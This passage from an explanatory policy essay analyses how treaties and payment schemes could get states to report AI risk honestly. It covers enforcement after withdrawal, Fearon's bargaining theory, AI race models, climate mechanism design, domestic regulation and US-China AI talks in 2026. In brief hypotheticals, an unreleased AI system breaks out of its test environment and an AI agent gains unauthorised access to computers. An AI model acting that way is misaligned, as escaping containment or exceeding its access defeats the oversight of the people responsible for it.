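C's contingent payment of 20 is the same kind of obligation. If C gave notice as soon as an AI incident looked likely, it might be out of the agreement before the incident occurred. By the formula for C's choice, a state that saw a four-in-five chance of avoiding payment would accept the contingent terms whatever it believed. The repayments on prepaid bets, the penalties for poor forecasts and Mezzetti's second round of payments have the same weakness.

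Treaty drafters can make it harder for a state to escape its debts by withdrawing. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal does not normally cancel existing obligations, so a treaty could state that the debt arises on the day of the incident. It could also require a notice period longer than the contract. But a creditor would still need a court, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

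A deposit held abroad is more secure because the holder can keep a large state's money against its will. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, much of it held in Belgium. But the freeze also gives China a reason to doubt that any Western holder would be neutral in a dispute over AI, and the United States would presumably have the same doubt about a holder in Shanghai.

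Lindahl prices and the pivotal tax don't have this problem if states pay before the programme starts, because nobody has to collect payments afterwards. But a pause in AI development can't be delivered in advance, because states would have to keep to it every day, and each could stop whenever the pause became too expensive.

### Estimates that states can't afford to show

Even a state that had joined and could be made to pay would need a belief to report. Its government may not have one, since its intelligence agency and industry ministry can have estimates of the danger that differ tenfold. If the government does settle on a figure, it may want to keep it secret for reasons unrelated to money.

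The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational rivals can fail to share what they know even when sharing would help both. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average, war would leave the first with 50 and the second with 30, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave the first between 50 and 70.

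Two states may fight if one doesn't know how strong the other is, even when both would do better to agree on a split. If a strong state claims a 60% chance of winning, its opponent has reason to doubt it, because a weaker state would claim the same to get a better split. The strong state could prove its strength by showing its weapons or plans, but that might help the opponent prepare for them. Fearon concludes that private information leads to war only when states also have an incentive to misrepresent it. Another of his explanations for war is that a state may not be able to trust its rival to keep a bargain once the balance of power shifts.

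Evidence of AI risk can reveal a government's capabilities. Suppose state A puts the risk at 10% because an unreleased system broke out of its test environment. The test records would be the best way to convince state C, but they would also show C how capable the system is. Even without the records, a sudden rise in A's estimate suggests that A has built something new, if governments believe that more capable systems are more dangerous.

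None of the payment formulas in these schemes accounts for a state's wish to hide its risk estimate from rivals. With K at $100 billion, the quadratic rule costs state A an average of $1 billion for reporting no risk. If A thought an honest report would cost it $20 billion by alerting a rival, it would report no risk and pay the penalty. The pivotal tax makes honesty a dominant strategy only if no state cares what its report reveals. Sealing the reports would help keep them from rivals, but a state would have to trust the organiser, and rivals might work out its report from the payments.

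Sharing can also change how dangerous the race is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models two competing developers. Each has capability x and chooses a level of safety, s, which lowers its performance to x − s. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and less safety raises the chance of a disaster that harms both.

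A number called decisiveness sets how much a small lead matters. In the usual form of such a model, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance if it is 50. Emery and colleagues compare cases where capabilities are unknown to everyone, known only to their owners, or public.

Publishing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they turn out to be far apart, because the race already looks settled, but it makes them cut safety to get ahead if they turn out to be close. Emery and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, where the better performer almost always wins. When luck matters more, publishing capabilities often makes the race safer. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2016) had suggested that public information is more dangerous in general, but in their model the better performer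 always wins.

They also find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety choices matter more to the total risk, partly because each side then leaves safety to the other. They give the wartime race for the atomic bomb as a real example. Some American physicists feared that a test would ignite the atmosphere and asked for time to check. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

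The model is a preliminary draft with only two players, who each choose once. They differ in capability but not in how dangerous they think the technology is, so the model can't show what happens when A and C reveal their beliefs. It does suggest that requiring states to back their estimates with evidence could be safest when one state is far ahead. That condition may not hold today. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, who says the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

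### Attempts to design around sovereignty in climate agreements

Climate economists have worked on the same obstacles for longer. *Mechanism Design for the Environment* (2003), a handbook chapter by Sandeep Baliga and Eric Maskin, surveys the theory for communities that all benefit from any reduction in pollution and each pay for their own cuts. Its main conclusion is that if nobody can be excluded from cleaner air, the result will not be efficient unless an authority compels the communities to take part.

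Countries have a reason to stay out of a joint agreement even when none of them has secrets. Suppose each of three identical countries gets a benefit of √(40 × r) when the three together spend r. If all three negotiate, they spend 90 in total, so each pays 30 and ends up 30 better off. If one stays out, the other two do best to spend 40 in total, so each pays 20 and ends up 20 better off, while the third pays nothing and ends up 40 better off. Each country would therefore prefer to be the one that stays out. Baliga and Maskin show that if countries can be compelled to take part, the familiar tools are available, including the Groves payments and the scheme of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet.

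David Martimort and Wilfried Sand-Zantman study voluntary agreements in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate-Change Agreements* (2016). They assume that each country privately knows how much its own effort would cost and that enforcement may be weak. They attribute inefficiency to the combination of private information, free-riding and weak enforcement. They also find that a short menu of options can come close to the best possible agreement. The option each country picks roughly reveals how costly effort is for it.

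A hypothetical AI example shows why such menus can work. Suppose that when any of three states restrains its laboratories, each of the three gains 10. Restraint costs a state either 15 or 40, and only that state knows which. The total gain of 30 makes restraint worthwhile for the group at a cost of 15 but not at 40, and no state would restrain itself without an agreement because its own gain is only 10. Under the agreement, a state that restrains itself receives 4 from each of the others. A low-cost state then gains 10 + 8 − 15 = 3 by restraining, while a high-cost state would lose 22, so each makes the best choice for the group. The payments balance, and no state has any reason to lie about its cost.

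The agreement discourages a state from leaving through the threat that restraint would then stop, but this threat is not very believable. With the payment unchanged, a low-cost state among the other two would receive only 4 and would lose 1 by restraining, so restraint would stop and the state that left would get nothing. But the two remaining states would benefit from raising the payment to 6 and carrying on, and a state thinking of leaving would know it. To make the threat believable, they would have to bind themselves in advance to give up, which is another promise that nobody enforces.

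The larger difficulty is that these menus suit countries that agree on the danger but hide their costs, not governments that disagree about AI catastrophe. If C thinks each partner's restraint is worth 1 to it instead of 10, it would refuse to join because it would have to pay 4 for something it values at 1. The organiser could charge C less, but only after finding out what C believes.

### What a domestic regulator can do

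A government dealing with its own companies faces far fewer of these obstacles. It can require a company to take part as a condition of operating, use its treasury to absorb a surplus or cover a deficit, and go to court over unpaid bills. It can also demand internal documents, so a company that reported a 1% risk to a regulator would be in trouble if its own staff had written 10%.

The economist Evan Kwerel proposed a rule of this kind for pollution in 1977. The regulator asks companies how much it would cost them to clean up, then issues the number of permits that would be right if the answers were true. It also offers to buy back unused permits at the price those answers imply. Exaggerating costs puts more permits on the market but also props up their price, while understating costs makes permits scarce and expensive. Each company therefore does best by answering honestly if the others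 do. The scheme requires that companies cannot opt out and that a treasury can buy the permits.

American law already makes nuclear power companies liable for a charge that depends on later events. Under the Price–Anderson Act, each reactor must carry private insurance. If an accident at any reactor causes more damage than its insurance covers, the owner of every reactor has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. An owner can't avoid the charge by leaving the scheme after an accident, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, because its licence requires it to take part. The shared charge also gives owners a reason to watch one another's safety.

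Companies can still lobby, move abroad or go bankrupt, and a regulator can't compel anyone without a law. The American approach to advanced AI has so far been voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed an accord (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of oversight: controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is not a law and names no common auditor or testing method, so it doesn't use the powers that would make an honesty scheme easier to run at home than abroad.

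### The diplomatic position in late November 2026

Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, during their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in a Chinese state-run newspaper. Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington. Afterwards the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) explains. China's foreign ministry confirmed both steps, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

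In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for the third time that year. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

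The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the American state broadcaster. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Each side gave up little by announcing the agreement, and neither could prove that the other had broken it.

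The incident channel is still at an early stage. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country was a likely trigger for such a notification. He also thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information. States would need the same reporting rules and agreed threshold before they could tie payments to an indicator event.

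The US and China are still competing over technology while they negotiate. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Xi and Trump expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

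No government appears to have proposed that states bear a larger burden when they report more risk. There is no mention of cost sharing in the published accounts of the dialogue, and VOA reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

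If no payments depended on such a conversation, neither government would save money by understating the danger or earn anything by being honest. But a government that expected a later treaty to divide costs by what each had said would have a reason to give low estimates from the first meeting.
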